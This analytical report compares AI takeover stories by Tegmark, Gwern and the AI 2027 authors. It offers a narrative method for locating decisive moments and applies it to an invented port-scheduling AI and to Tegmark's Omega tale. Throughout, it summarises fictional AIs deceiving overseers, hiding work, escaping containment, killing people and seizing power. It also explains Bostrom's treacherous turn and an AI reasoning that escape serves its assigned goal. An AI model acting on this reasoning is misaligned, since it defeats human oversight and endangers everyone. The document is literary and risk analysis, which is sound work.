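# AI takeover stories by forecasters and researchers, 2017 to 2025: where the plots turn on one moment and where they do not

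## The three stories and the people who wrote them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence, or a small group of people who control one, gains lasting control over the world. Novelists and playwrights have imagined versions of it since the nineteenth century. More recently, people who study AI or try to predict its course have written takeover stories with much more technical detail, to show how a takeover might happen. Three of these are the prelude to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022), and *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by a team of five. The *AI 2027* team are forecasters, but the term fits the other two writers only loosely. Tegmark is a physicist who leads an organisation concerned with AI risk, and Branwen is an independent writer on machine learning.

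### The texts

Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote *Life 3.0* for general readers, and Alfred A. Knopf published it in 2017. The prelude is roughly 6,000 words long and requires no technical knowledge. Nautilus magazine reprinted the story on its own as *The Last Invention of Man*.

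The Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus whose one outstanding skill is programming other AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, and by Sunday night they are watching an animated film it has made. Because they fear it might escape, they keep it off the internet and act on the world themselves. They sell its work on an online marketplace for small tasks, then found a media company, then release many inventions through firms nobody can trace to them. Their news channels win the public's trust and, after about two years, begin to steer politics. Parties running on the Omegas' programme win one election after another, and a charitable alliance the Omegas control takes over the work of governments. The story ends with the Omegas running the planet and their purpose still secret.

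Branwen, who usually goes by Gwern, published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on his own website in 2022. The title mimics Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered unwanted help in old versions of Microsoft Office, and alludes to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An audio version lasts an hour and five minutes. Gwern wrote for people who already follow machine learning. The story mixes jokes about research culture with serious claims about how large models learn, and an annotated version points readers to the papers behind those claims.

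In the story, a researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook, starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. During the night the experiment produces HQU, a system that has a concept of itself as an agent in the world. HQU finds an old text about an evil AI named Clippy, notices how well the description fits its own situation, and gradually starts to act as Clippy would. It breaks into an outside server and copies itself there, steals cryptocurrency to rent computers, and then infects about a billion devices. By the following Thursday, human networks have gone down and a far more capable successor, Clippy2, has come online. Clippy2 destroys humanity, partly with swarms of tiny machines, and within a month it is preparing for possible rivals elsewhere in space. The last headings, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have no story under them.

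The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) on a dedicated website on 3 April 2025. It is by far the longest of the three texts, at well over 15,000 words with its margin notes, plus more than twenty appendices. The main story is for a broad public, while the notes and appendices give specialists figures they can dispute. The story begins in mid-2025 and moves forward a month or a few months at a time.

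In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs to speed up AI research itself. Spies and hackers working for the Chinese government steal one of them, Agent-2, for OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, and the two countries race. In September 2027 OpenBrain's staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a different ending for each decision. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to it, and AIs gain the trust of both governments and, in mid-2030, kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers expose Agent-4, shut it down and build AIs whose reasoning they can read, which leaves a small group of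 executives and officials with enormous power.

The team's claim to be forecasters rests largely on its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published a year-by-year prediction called "What 2026 Looks Like". OpenAI hired him a year later, and he left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. His co-author Scott Alexander reviewed the 2021 predictions in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and judged them remarkably good, though he also listed misses. Kokotajlo had predicted American limits on chip exports to China for 2024, but they came in 2022, and the surge of AI-written propaganda he expected never came. Alexander had an interest in a favourable verdict because he was introducing their joint work, but readers can check each prediction themselves. The other authors are Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting programme at the RAND Corporation,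 Thomas Larsen, who used to direct the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a leader of Harvard's AI safety student group. Alexander did some of the writing and takes no credit for the forecast. He described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so the team was not presenting 2027 as its central estimate.

### The ideas the plots rely on

All three plots depend on AI becoming much more capable than people, at least partly by having AI improve AI. The British mathematician Irving John Good made the classic argument for this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence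 explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Even so, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Tegmark quotes Good's argument near the start of his tale. The Omegas believe it, so they have made Prometheus skilled at programming AI and left it poor at much else.

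The argument is incomplete. Even if an ultraintelligent machine can design one better machine, an explosion requires many such steps in quick succession, so each improvement must not make the next one much harder to find. In an earlier version, Good (1962) guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby might cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that getting from there to a baby Newton would take only "a further small percentage". The rest of the argument depends on that guess about engineering. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' version, some 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person, speed up progress in AI methods only about fiftyfold, because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run all the experiments they could devise. Other critics doubt the starting point. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, cited in *A Model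 of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), thought it far from certain that people could ever build an AI of human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could go on to build more intelligent ones.

Good's argument doesn't determine how long the process takes. Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. Gwern's subtitle includes the term "hard takeoff", which is another name for a fast one. *AI 2027* also has a fast takeoff, though a less extreme one. In Alexander's summary, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The length of a takeoff is separate from the time it takes to gain control of the world. Prometheus becomes extremely capable in a weekend, but the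 Omegas then spend years turning that ability into power.

The usual answer to how much power an AI needs to take over is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Barrett and Baum build their analysis of AI catastrophe around this idea, as a chain of five steps: people create an AI that can improve itself; it does so, and a takeoff begins; the takeoff produces a superintelligence; the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage; and it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe.

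Separating the last two steps matters for reading takeover stories because an AI could hold a decisive advantage for years before anything visibly terrible happened. Barrett and Baum allow that something might deter it from ever using the advantage for harm. If it does attack, the chance to prevent the attack may have passed long before. Their chain also assumes that the AI itself holds the advantage, whereas in Tegmark's tale the AI works for the people who hold it.

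Bostrom also came up with the idea that best explains why the people in such stories fail to see trouble coming, which he called the treacherous turn. He describes it in a passage that circulates online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. While an AI is weak, it behaves well, and its behavior improves as it grows more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to remake the world according to its own values. Bostrom imagines that in the years before the turn, self-driving vehicles have fewer accidents as their software improves and military robots hit fewer bystanders, so everyone concludes from real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a promising new system in a sealed environment, find that it behaves very well, and let it out.

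Both a safe system and a dangerous one that understands its position would probably behave well in the test, so more tests of the same kind do not help much. Looking inside the system might help if researchers had tools that the AI could not fool, and a good part of *AI 2027* describes the attempt to get them.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned from the start to deceive anyone. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time it pursues that goal by being helpful and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal more reliably. If it cannot yet overpower anyone who objects, it has a reason to keep quiet until it can.

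### The older plot, and the question

Fiction had a simpler plot, in which a machine built as a tool gains a mind of its own and rebels against its makers. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country destroys its machinery out of fear after a philosopher suggests that machines may evolve consciousness and enslave humanity. A survey of the genre, *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, traces the plot through Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1893), in which a chess-playing automaton loses a game and strangles its inventor in anger, to Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which a scientist gives consciousness to a metal brain and it builds an army of giants while he is away. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends in a revolt of artificial workers. In the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) treated Frankenstein's monster,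 the sorcerer's apprentice and the androids of pulp magazines as examples of a single old fear, now directed at the electronic computer. The humans usually had a way out, and Time's essay *The Mind in the Machine* noted the paradox that fictional machines are always about to take command of the world, yet a man can always beat them.

Researchers who worry about AI have mostly tried to avoid this plot. The Singularity Institute, an early organisation in the field that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed as science fiction the "robot rebellion" of machines that resent their low status. It thought indifference was the more likely danger, since an AI might want the resources that people need to live. Muehlhauser (2012) argued that an intelligence explosion was likely without assuming that intelligent machines would be conscious, so his argument doesn't require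 a machine to wake up. Bostrom's treacherous turn can look like an awakening to the people it surprises, but the AI in his electrode example had its goal from the start.

Gwern's story, despite its technical detail, has a machine wake in the night. A writer who leaves out the awakening still has to decide whether the story turns on one moment, and which one. The plot could turn on a sudden gain in ability or on a choice somebody makes, or control could pass from people to machines so gradually that no single scene contains the loss. Which of these stories have one decisive moment, and what kind of moment is it? Who can still change the outcome then or later?

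## How to find the decisive moments in a takeover story

Two readers of the same takeover story can disagree about where humanity lost, because one remembers the attack and the other remembers an ignored warning. Comparing stories as different as Tegmark's, Gwern's and *AI 2027* requires asking the same questions of each. The five steps below are one way to do this. The procedure is new to this report and combines narrative theory with writing on AI risk.

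1. List the events of the story in the order in which they happen, with their dates.
2. Mark each event as a capability jump, an awakening, a deciding choice, the point of no return, the open seizure, or none of these.
3. Delete each event in turn and ask whether the ending still follows.
4. Count the deciders, and keep them apart from the characters who only react.
5. Measure the time between the marked events.

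A capability jump is a large gain in a system's abilities over a short time. An awakening is the moment when a system first recognises itself as an agent or acquires aims of its own. A deciding choice is a choice by a person, group or machine that the story presents as open and that settles which way events go. The point of no return is the time after which nobody in the story could prevent the takeover, whether or not anyone notices. The open seizure is the event that makes the takeover visible, such as an attack or the end of human government. One event can fit two of these definitions. A decider is a person, group or machine that would have changed the ending by choosing differently. The "ending" means who controls the world when the story stops, whatever happens in the last scene.

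### Events a plot cannot lose

The deletion test comes from the French critic Roland Barthes. In an essay translated in *Image–Music–Text*, Barthes (1966) divided the events of a narrative into two classes. In one of his examples, the telephone rings while James Bond is on night duty, and the story will go a different way depending on whether he answers. Barthes called events that open or close an alternative like this cardinal functions, or nuclei. Between the ring and the answer, a writer can add any number of small actions, such as Bond walking to the desk, picking up a receiver or putting down his cigarette, which Barthes called catalysers. Cutting a nucleus changes what happens in the story, whereas cutting a catalyser changes only how the story reads.

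In *Story and Discourse* (1978), the American theorist Seymour Chatman renamed the two classes kernels and satellites. A kernel is a moment of choice, such as when Huck Finn can stay at home or set off down the river. A satellite involves no choice and only works out the consequences of one made at a kernel, which is why the procedure counts deciders separately from the rest of the cast. Chatman also distinguished story-time, which is how long the events last, from discourse-time, which is how long they take to read. For example, the final headings of Gwern's story cover a century but take a few seconds to read. The intervals in the last step are in story-time.

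Chatman thought that readers easily agree on which events are kernels, but he granted in a footnote that the critic Jonathan Culler had raised a fair question about how readers identify them. Culler pointed out that Chatman had no procedure for picking out the kernels in a James Joyce story, and that Chatman could recognise the first one only after he had finished reading and with the help of plots he already knew. Relying on familiar plots is risky with takeover stories, because a reader brought up on robot rebellions will tend to find an awakening whether or not the text has one.

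Agreement may also be harder to reach than Chatman thought. Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026), in *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, asked online workers to choose the most important sentence in each of 500 five-sentence stories. On average, the workers' answers were as divided as if each story had two equally good candidates. When a second group judged 50 of the stories, the two groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *AI 2027* is thousands of sentences long, which leaves far more room for dispute. However, the workers' question was vaguer than whether the ending still follows. A reader who answers that second question has to give a reason from the text, which someone else can check.

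Who applies the test also matters. In *Modeling Event Salience in Narratives via Barthes' Cardinal Functions* (2020), Otake, Yokoi and colleagues automated the test on 15 Russian folktales. They removed one sentence at a time and used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how much less probable the rest of the tale became. At its best, the method scored 0.280 at finding the important events, where 1 is perfect and guessing scored 0.213. A simpler method, favouring sentences with distinctive words, scored 0.279. Otake and colleagues suggested that a better judge would need knowledge of the world. To see why *Cinderella* stops making sense if the prince never falls in love, one has to know that people in such tales marry for love.

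Readers' opinions about AI can distort the deletion test. Someone who doubts that software could ever escape from a laboratory might delete the escape and everything after it. The test therefore has to use the causes that the story itself supplies, however implausible they seem. Readers also shouldn't invent a rival company that could take the leading company's place, but if the story mentions one a few months behind, deleting the leader's breakthrough may only delay the ending.

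Risk analysts use a similar test. Barrett and Baum modeled AI catastrophe as a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to produce a failure. Their model requires all six of these conditions: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the first self-improving AI, containment fails, human attempts to make its goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. The first is as necessary as the others, though it is a fact about the world and not anyone's decision. An event in a story is decisive only if the plot needs it and things could also have gone differently at that point. A long story will have many events that the plot needs, but most will not meet the second condition.

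### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some stories may have no such event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligence. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that an existential catastrophe is by its nature "the decisive moment of human history". Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

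Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses differ in whether the trouble starts from one superintelligence or many ordinary AI systems, whether it spreads everywhere at once or through particular parts of society, and whether it accelerates immediately or builds up gradually. She treats each set of answers as a package, but a story can mix them. Tegmark's Prometheus is a single, enormously capable system, but its owners take years to gain power with it.

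Her own example also combines slow and sudden changes. It is set in 2040. Over the preceding years, AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, extended surveillance and eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Deleting the attack would probably not change the ending, although it is the most dramatic event and Kasirzadeh calls it the tipping point. She describes a society so fragile that another, fairly modest shock could bring it down. Deleting any one of the earlier harms may not change the ending either, because the others remain. Only deleting most of the decline would clearly change it. When no single deletion makes a difference but deleting a whole stretch of the story does, the loss in that stretch is accumulative.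 Her example also has no obvious decider. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual accounts in general for this omission, since people would be likely to organise and fight back.

### The steps applied to an invented story

Suppose a short takeover story consists of these six events:

- 3 March: Tally, an AI that schedules ships for a port company, comes out of a training run able to rewrite its own software.
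- 10 March: An engineer reports that Tally is hiding some of its work. The operations director could switch it off at the cost of a day's traffic, but she leaves it running.
- 2 June: The last of the world's forty largest ports installs Tally. It now has copies in so many countries that nobody could switch them all off.
- 20 August: A crane under Tally's control drops a container on the engineer's car and kills him.
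- 5 November: Ministers from twelve countries debate a ban on Tally and reject it by seven votes to five.
- 1 December: Tally stops every ship in the forty ports. Food runs short, and governments accept its terms.

The author also wrote a second ending, in which the ministers vote for the ban and a student then happens to discover a flaw that disables every copy of Tally at once.

Most of the marks are easy to assign. The training run is a capability jump, the director makes a deciding choice, the point of no return comes around 2 June, and the December stoppage is the open seizure. The story has no awakening. The ministers' vote looks like a second deciding choice, so it keeps that mark until the deletion test.

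Without the training run, Tally goes on scheduling ships. Removing the director's decision to leave Tally alone changes nothing, because Tally also keeps running if nobody decides anything. A reader testing a choice therefore has to replace it with the option the character refused. If the director switches Tally off, the story ends.

If we delete the fortieth port from the story, Tally is still in thirty-nine others and little changes. If we delete the whole spread, Tally is in only one company, which can still shut it down. The spread is therefore necessary to the outcome, although no single installation is, and 2 June is only an estimate of when it had gone too far. Deleting the engineer's death doesn't affect the outcome. If the ministers vote the other way, they have a ban they cannot enforce, so their vote is no longer marked as decisive. Without the December stoppage, Tally would still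 run the ports and nobody could remove it, but fewer people would know.

That leaves the director as the only decider. Each port manager could have refused Tally, but only for one port, and they never act together in the story. Tally could in theory have behaved differently too, but it never hesitates in the story, so its conduct does not count as an open choice.

| Kind of event | Event and date | Does the ending follow without it? | Deciders | Time since the previous marked event |
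|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Training run, 3 March | No | None | – |
| Awakening | None | – | – | – |
| Deciding choice | Director leaves Tally on, 10 March | No, if she switches it off | The director | 1 week |
| Point of no return | Tally is in all forty ports, about 2 June | No, if the whole spread goes | None | 12 weeks |
| Open seizure | Shipping stops, 1 December | Yes | None | 26 weeks |

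### Four mistakes

Nothing in the story supports the idea that governments gave in because the killing had frightened them, but a reader will probably remember the crane best and may come to think so. Barthes thought that narrative depends on this confusion, in which readers assume that what comes later was caused by what came before. He also insisted that a nucleus is a moment of risk and may look insignificant. In Tally's story, the nucleus is a director's decision not to lose a day's traffic.

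A story can have many characters but few who decide its outcome. An author could give the twelve ministers names, rivalries and half the book, and they would still be reacting to something they could not stop. Long debates can make the outcome seem open well after it has stopped depending on the people debating.

Another mistake is to treat the date of the attack as the date humans lost control. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return could come years before AIs have political control. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still locked up, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers are about to build and release their own. In another, AI is so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow it down. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public reasoning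 so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. He added that human influence might fade over several years rather than vanish on one day, so a table may need a range of dates.

His point of no return is the day that one group, the people trying to reduce AI risk, loses its influence. The procedure covers everyone in the story, so it usually gives a later date. In both cases, "could prevent" has to mean what people have the knowledge and means to do. The flaw in Tally was presumably there all along, but nobody could use it to stop the takeover while nobody knew about it. If undiscovered remedies counted, hardly any story would have a point of no return.

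Finally, when a story has two endings, the outcome may not have been most open at the point where they divide. Kokotajlo and colleagues first finished the ending of *AI 2027* in which the race continues, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They may still have put the branch at a moment when things could have gone either way. But *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, the more important choices came before the vote that divides the two endings.

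One way to check a branch point is to count what else has to go right after the better choice. Tally's director only had to switch it off, while the ministers needed a ban and also needed a student to get very lucky.

### The table for the three stories

The blank table below is for Tegmark's story, Gwern's story and *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* has two endings, so any row about events after the committee's vote needs a separate entry for each ending.

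| Kind of event | Event and date | Does the ending follow without it? | Deciders | Time since the previous marked event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | | | | |
| Awakening | | | | |
| Deciding choice | | | | |
| Point of no return | | | | |
| Open seizure | | | | |

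## Tegmark's Omega Team: a breakthrough in one weekend, then years of taking power

Tegmark tells the first day of his prelude almost hour by hour, then moves faster and faster until he stops giving dates. In the text that Nautilus reprinted, the main events happen in this order:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Months before the launch | The Omegas set up shell companies and thousands of false accounts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They drop a plan to sell computer games and prepare a media company instead. |
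| Friday, 9 a.m. | They start Prometheus. |
| Friday, 10 a.m. | Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself, which is still below human level. |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the Omegas' benchmarks. |
| Friday night | Programs written by Prometheus begin earning money on Mechanical Turk. |
| Sunday night | The Omegas watch its first film. |
| The next Friday | The media company's website opens. |
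| One month later | The site takes in $10 million a day. |
| Three months after opening | It takes in over $100 million a day. |
| Within a year | The Omegas add free news channels around the world. |
| Within two years | Their engineers build far better computer hardware than anyone else has, and the Omegas keep it secret. |
| About two years in | The news channels, which have won the public's trust, start to persuade. |
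| Later, with no date | Parties with the Omegas' programme win elections in one country after another, and the Humanitarian Alliance takes on the role of a world government. |

### The weekend

The capability jump takes less than three days. On Friday morning Prometheus is slightly worse than the Omegas at programming AI systems, but it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to finish an energy drink. By Sunday it can watch a two-hour film in about a minute. The first film it makes, an animated comedy, moves some of the Omegas to tears.

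The prelude doesn't explain how the redesigns work, but Tegmark (2017) gives the missing assumptions in the fourth chapter of *Life 3.0*. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level, it doubles at regular intervals, as a population does when births rise in proportion to the number of parents. In the prelude, each doubling takes hours or days. Tegmark, following Bostrom, thinks further improvements could become either harder or easier to find as AI passes the human level.

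Prometheus also starts with a vast amount of hardware, which the Omegas have used to make up for poor software, so better software can produce many doublings without new chips. The Omegas have also stored a copy of much of the web, and as Prometheus improves, it can learn from more of that copy.

The takeoff looks sudden partly because of where Tegmark begins the story. In his discussion of cost, he imagines a first human-level AI that costs $1 million for every hour of work. It would make headlines, but its makers would keep paying human programmers to improve it, because people would be so much cheaper. It would make sense to let the AI take over the job only when its cost had dropped well below a programmer's wage. Prometheus is already past that stage at nine on Friday, and Tegmark leaves out however many years the Omegas spent getting there.

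The ending depends on this jump. Without it, the Omegas have a subhuman program and shell companies with nothing to sell. They believe someone less idealistic would build such an AI if they didn't, but no rival appears in the story to take their place.

### The money

By Friday night Prometheus can do about half the task types on Mechanical Turk acceptably well. For each type, it writes a small program that does only that task. The Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon and earn more than $2 for every dollar they spend. Customers usually pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles every eight hours.

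Tegmark's arithmetic is right. A sum that doubles in eight hours grows by 2^(1/8) − 1 per hour, or about 9 per cent. Three doublings a day multiply it by 2³, or eight. He doesn't give the starting sum, but if the Omegas began at 8 p.m. on Friday and made $1 million over the whole of Sunday, they needed only about $13,000.

Their plan for computer games would have been slower but could have continued for longer. They expected to spend $1 million on computing, finish a game in a day and sell $250 million worth of it in the following week. That is about eight doublings in eight days (2^8 = 256). Doubling daily requires compound growth of about 2.9 per cent an hour, which Tegmark rounds to 3.

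Film revenue grows far more slowly than either. It goes from $10 million to $100 million a day in two months, doubling roughly every eighteen days. That would be extremely fast for a real company, but the Omegas began with a doubling time of eight hours.

### Why it then takes years

The first limit is the number of tasks on Mechanical Turk, where the Omegas find they can't make more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. They also consider the stock market, but new derivatives rules introduced after a crash the year before limit what they could do there, and they expect to earn more from their own products.

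Secrecy also slows them down. Prometheus soon learns to simulate actors who look exactly like real people, but the Omegas stick to animation because live-action films would lead people to ask who the actors are. They hire human screenwriters as cover and spend part of their revenue on disinformation when people begin to speculate that they have a powerful AI. When they get better computer hardware, they use it only to upgrade Prometheus, since selling it would help competitors.

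Physical inventions advance only as fast as people can understand and build them. Prometheus could design robotic factories, but the Omegas refuse to build any that it could control directly, because they fear that it would use them to escape. Instead, they hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them reports by Prometheus, which each group believes came from colleagues at another site. Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, and it orders the inventions to suit the people building them, beginning with tools that they can master quickly and use to make better tools.

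Public opinion also takes time to change, so the Omegas wait until viewers trust their news channels before they use them to persuade anyone.

### One plan and a world that reacts to it

The takeover involves a huge number of people, most of whom believe they are acting for their own reasons. In politically divided countries, the Omegas run a separate news channel for each side, apparently under different owners. The channels are free and carry no advertising. Competitors can't make a profit, so they sell, usually to groups that later turn out to belong to the Omegas. Well-paid reporters expose real scandals without knowing that many of the tips they receive, apparently from the public, come from Prometheus.

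The Omegas then use the channels to build support for a programme of democracy, tax cuts, smaller budgets for social services and the military, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Much of this weakens governments, and the Omegas' companies take over the services that governments give up. Prometheus picks the candidates who will stand for the programme. Voters choose freely between the parties, but most of what they know about them comes from the Omegas' channels.

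Tegmark describes many powerful opponents of the takeover and explains why they fail. The Omegas have taken most of the slogans of parties on the right. Parties on the left oppose the cuts to services but can't deny that poverty is falling. Old industries all ask for bailouts at once and end up competing for the same limited funds. Most voters are better off. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of the world earned about 4 per cent of the world's income, so even doubling their income would cost only about another 4 per cent. The story therefore offers an answer to Jedlička's objection that people would organise and resist a gradual takeover, but the answer depends on an AI that can out-plan every opponent at once.

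The Omegas win so many elections that losing any one of them would not change the outcome. Without the whole campaign of news, charity and elections, though, they would be very rich but control no country. By the test used for Kasirzadeh's example, the loss of control in this part of the story is therefore accumulative. But in her example many separate harms happen to add up, whereas here one team directs everything. That makes the takeover easier to stop in one respect, because a single journalist who traced the companies back to their owners could have endangered all of it.

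### The argument about games

The Omegas seriously disagree about their plan only once, when they are keen to sell games and a cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it. The team doesn't know how Prometheus's goals will change as it improves itself, so they have kept it off the internet and let it communicate only by sending messages and documents to a computer they control. They run the programs it writes for Mechanical Turk inside a very simple simulated computer. For a transcription task, this computer can take in one sound file and put out one text file. After each task they erase the program's memory and reinstall the program.

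A game can't run under those conditions because it needs full use of the player's machine, where the Omegas couldn't supervise it. The same problem rules out most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Omegas choose films because a film can't run a hidden program, and the media company later gives them the news channels they use to gain power.

Tegmark describes this episode after the first income from Mechanical Turk, but the decision must come before the launch, because the media company's website, marketing plan and press releases are ready before Prometheus becomes superintelligent.

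If the Omegas had ignored her objection, the games might have been harmless, and the Omegas would have become rich sooner and probably still ended up running the world. Or Prometheus might have escaped through the games and taken over instead. Her objection may therefore determine whether the Omegas or Prometheus rules, but it does little to prevent everyone else from being ruled by one of them.

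The launch is a less obvious case. The Omegas could have called it off, but nobody in the story suggests doing so, and they all fully support the plan. Like Tally, they never hesitate, so the launch does not count as an open choice. A reader who thinks people should always count as having a choice could mark the launch as a second deciding choice, made by the same team.

### Who is in control at the end

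The Omegas control Prometheus throughout the prelude, and it never awakens. It answers questions and gives advice, and they regard it as a perfect oracle.

The Omegas could abandon their plan at any time, so strictly the story has no point of no return. Everyone else does eventually lose the chance to stop them, though it is hard to say when. The Omegas fear that a powerful government will find out and shut them down or steal their code. By about the third month, outsiders suspect that the company has an advanced AI, so a government would have something to investigate, but none does. Once Prometheus's candidates are in office in most countries, probably no government would order a raid. The last chance to stop the Omegas from outside therefore falls somewhere between the third month and the election victories, which come some time after the second year.

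Nobody openly seizes power either. A few dictators resist and lose power in carefully arranged coups and uprisings, but most people are grateful to the Alliance. They can see that it functions as a world government, but they don't know who runs it. Tegmark ends the story by asking of the Omegas, "what specifically was their plan?"

### How chapter 4 continues the story

In chapter 4 Tegmark admits that he doesn't know the answer and tries out several continuations. In one, the CEO has had the ambitions of a Hitler or a Stalin all along and has hidden them from his team. He uses Prometheus to watch everyone and punish disobedience automatically, and Tegmark thinks such a state would be virtually impossible to overthrow. Nothing in the prelude rules out this version, in which one man decided the outcome and the other Omegas' idealism made no difference.

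In another version, armed agents raid the company's headquarters, arrest the Omegas and take Prometheus for the government, or perhaps for a foreign power whose soldiers are posing as federal agents. Tegmark says that hiding such a large project from state surveillance would be difficult even with the technology of 2017. This is a serious problem for the prelude, where the project has to stay secret for years despite involving lawyers, front companies and thousands of employees. Unlike the prelude, this version also has someone outside the company deciding what happens to the project.

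Tegmark then retells the story from the point of view of Prometheus. As it becomes superintelligent, it forms an accurate model of itself and the world, and understands that less intelligent beings are holding it captive. This fits half the definition of an awakening, because Prometheus recognises its own position but need not acquire a new aim. An outside observer might not notice the change, so whether the weekend includes an awakening can depend on the point of view from which the story is told.

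Prometheus could have a reason to escape even if it felt no resentment. If the Omegas had told it to help humanity flourish as quickly as possible, Tegmark writes, its situation would be like that of the only adult to survive a disease, whom kindergartners have locked in a cell and told to help humanity flourish. The adult could do this faster outside the cell, and Prometheus could likewise conclude that escaping the Omegas would help it achieve the goal they gave it.

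In the version where Prometheus escapes, it follows much the same plan as the Omegas but without their caution. It sells the games they were afraid to sell and makes $250 million in the first week, or more than $35 million a day. The Omegas' site took a month to reach $10 million a day. This suggests that much of the delay in the prelude came from the Omegas' precautions rather than from limits on what Prometheus could do.

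This version also has a clearer point of no return, which comes once Prometheus has hidden factories that can run without people. Tegmark writes that even the firmest sceptics would have agreed it was unstoppable, had they known. The last of them accept that people have lost control only much later, when robots start to settle the solar system.

All these versions have a fast takeoff and end with one power in control of the Earth. Tegmark points out that the two go together and that researchers disagree about whether either is likely. If the takeoff lasted decades, other companies would have time to catch up. Several would then compete for the work on Mechanical Turk, the price would fall to almost nothing, and nobody would make the profits that funded the Omegas' rise. The later stages of the prelude are gradual, but they depend on a lead the Omegas gained in a weekend. Tegmark thinks a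 slow takeoff would be more likely to leave many independent powers in balance, but he describes that world only in general terms and never as a story as detailed as the prelude.

### Impett's criticism

Leonardo Impett, reviewing the book for the British left-wing journal New Left Review, objected that Tegmark disregards the practical difficulty of building a superintelligence and neglects the role of AI systems in global capitalism. The first objection is a fair criticism of the prelude, where Prometheus gets from its first version to its fifth in five hours without a failed experiment or a wrong turn. The economist Robin Hanson made a narrower complaint in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias. Tegmark defines "Life 3.0" as life that can redesign its own hardware, but Hanson found little in the book about such redesign. In the prelude, the new hardware appears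 in one short passage, and Tegmark doesn't connect any later event to it.

The complaint about capitalism is only partly fair. Much of the plot is about monopoly, hidden ownership and what happens to companies that can't compete, and chapter 4 explains why the Omegas' profits would vanish if they had rivals. But Tegmark says little about the people at the bottom of this economy. The story describes tens of thousands of them competing for work on Mechanical Turk, then never mentions them again. If there were 50,000, the Omegas' $1 million a day would equal $20 a day for each, so the programs have probably taken a large share of the workers' income.

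Impett also reported that many AI researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, which weakens the general doubt, but it is still a good objection to the hardware research in the prelude. Prometheus discovers new physical effects and manufacturing methods before anyone tests them, and the human engineers mostly confirm that it was right. Real research needs experiments because even very good theories turn out to be wrong or incomplete. If Prometheus had needed many rounds of trial and error, the tech boom would have come later and the Omegas would have had to keep their secret for longer.

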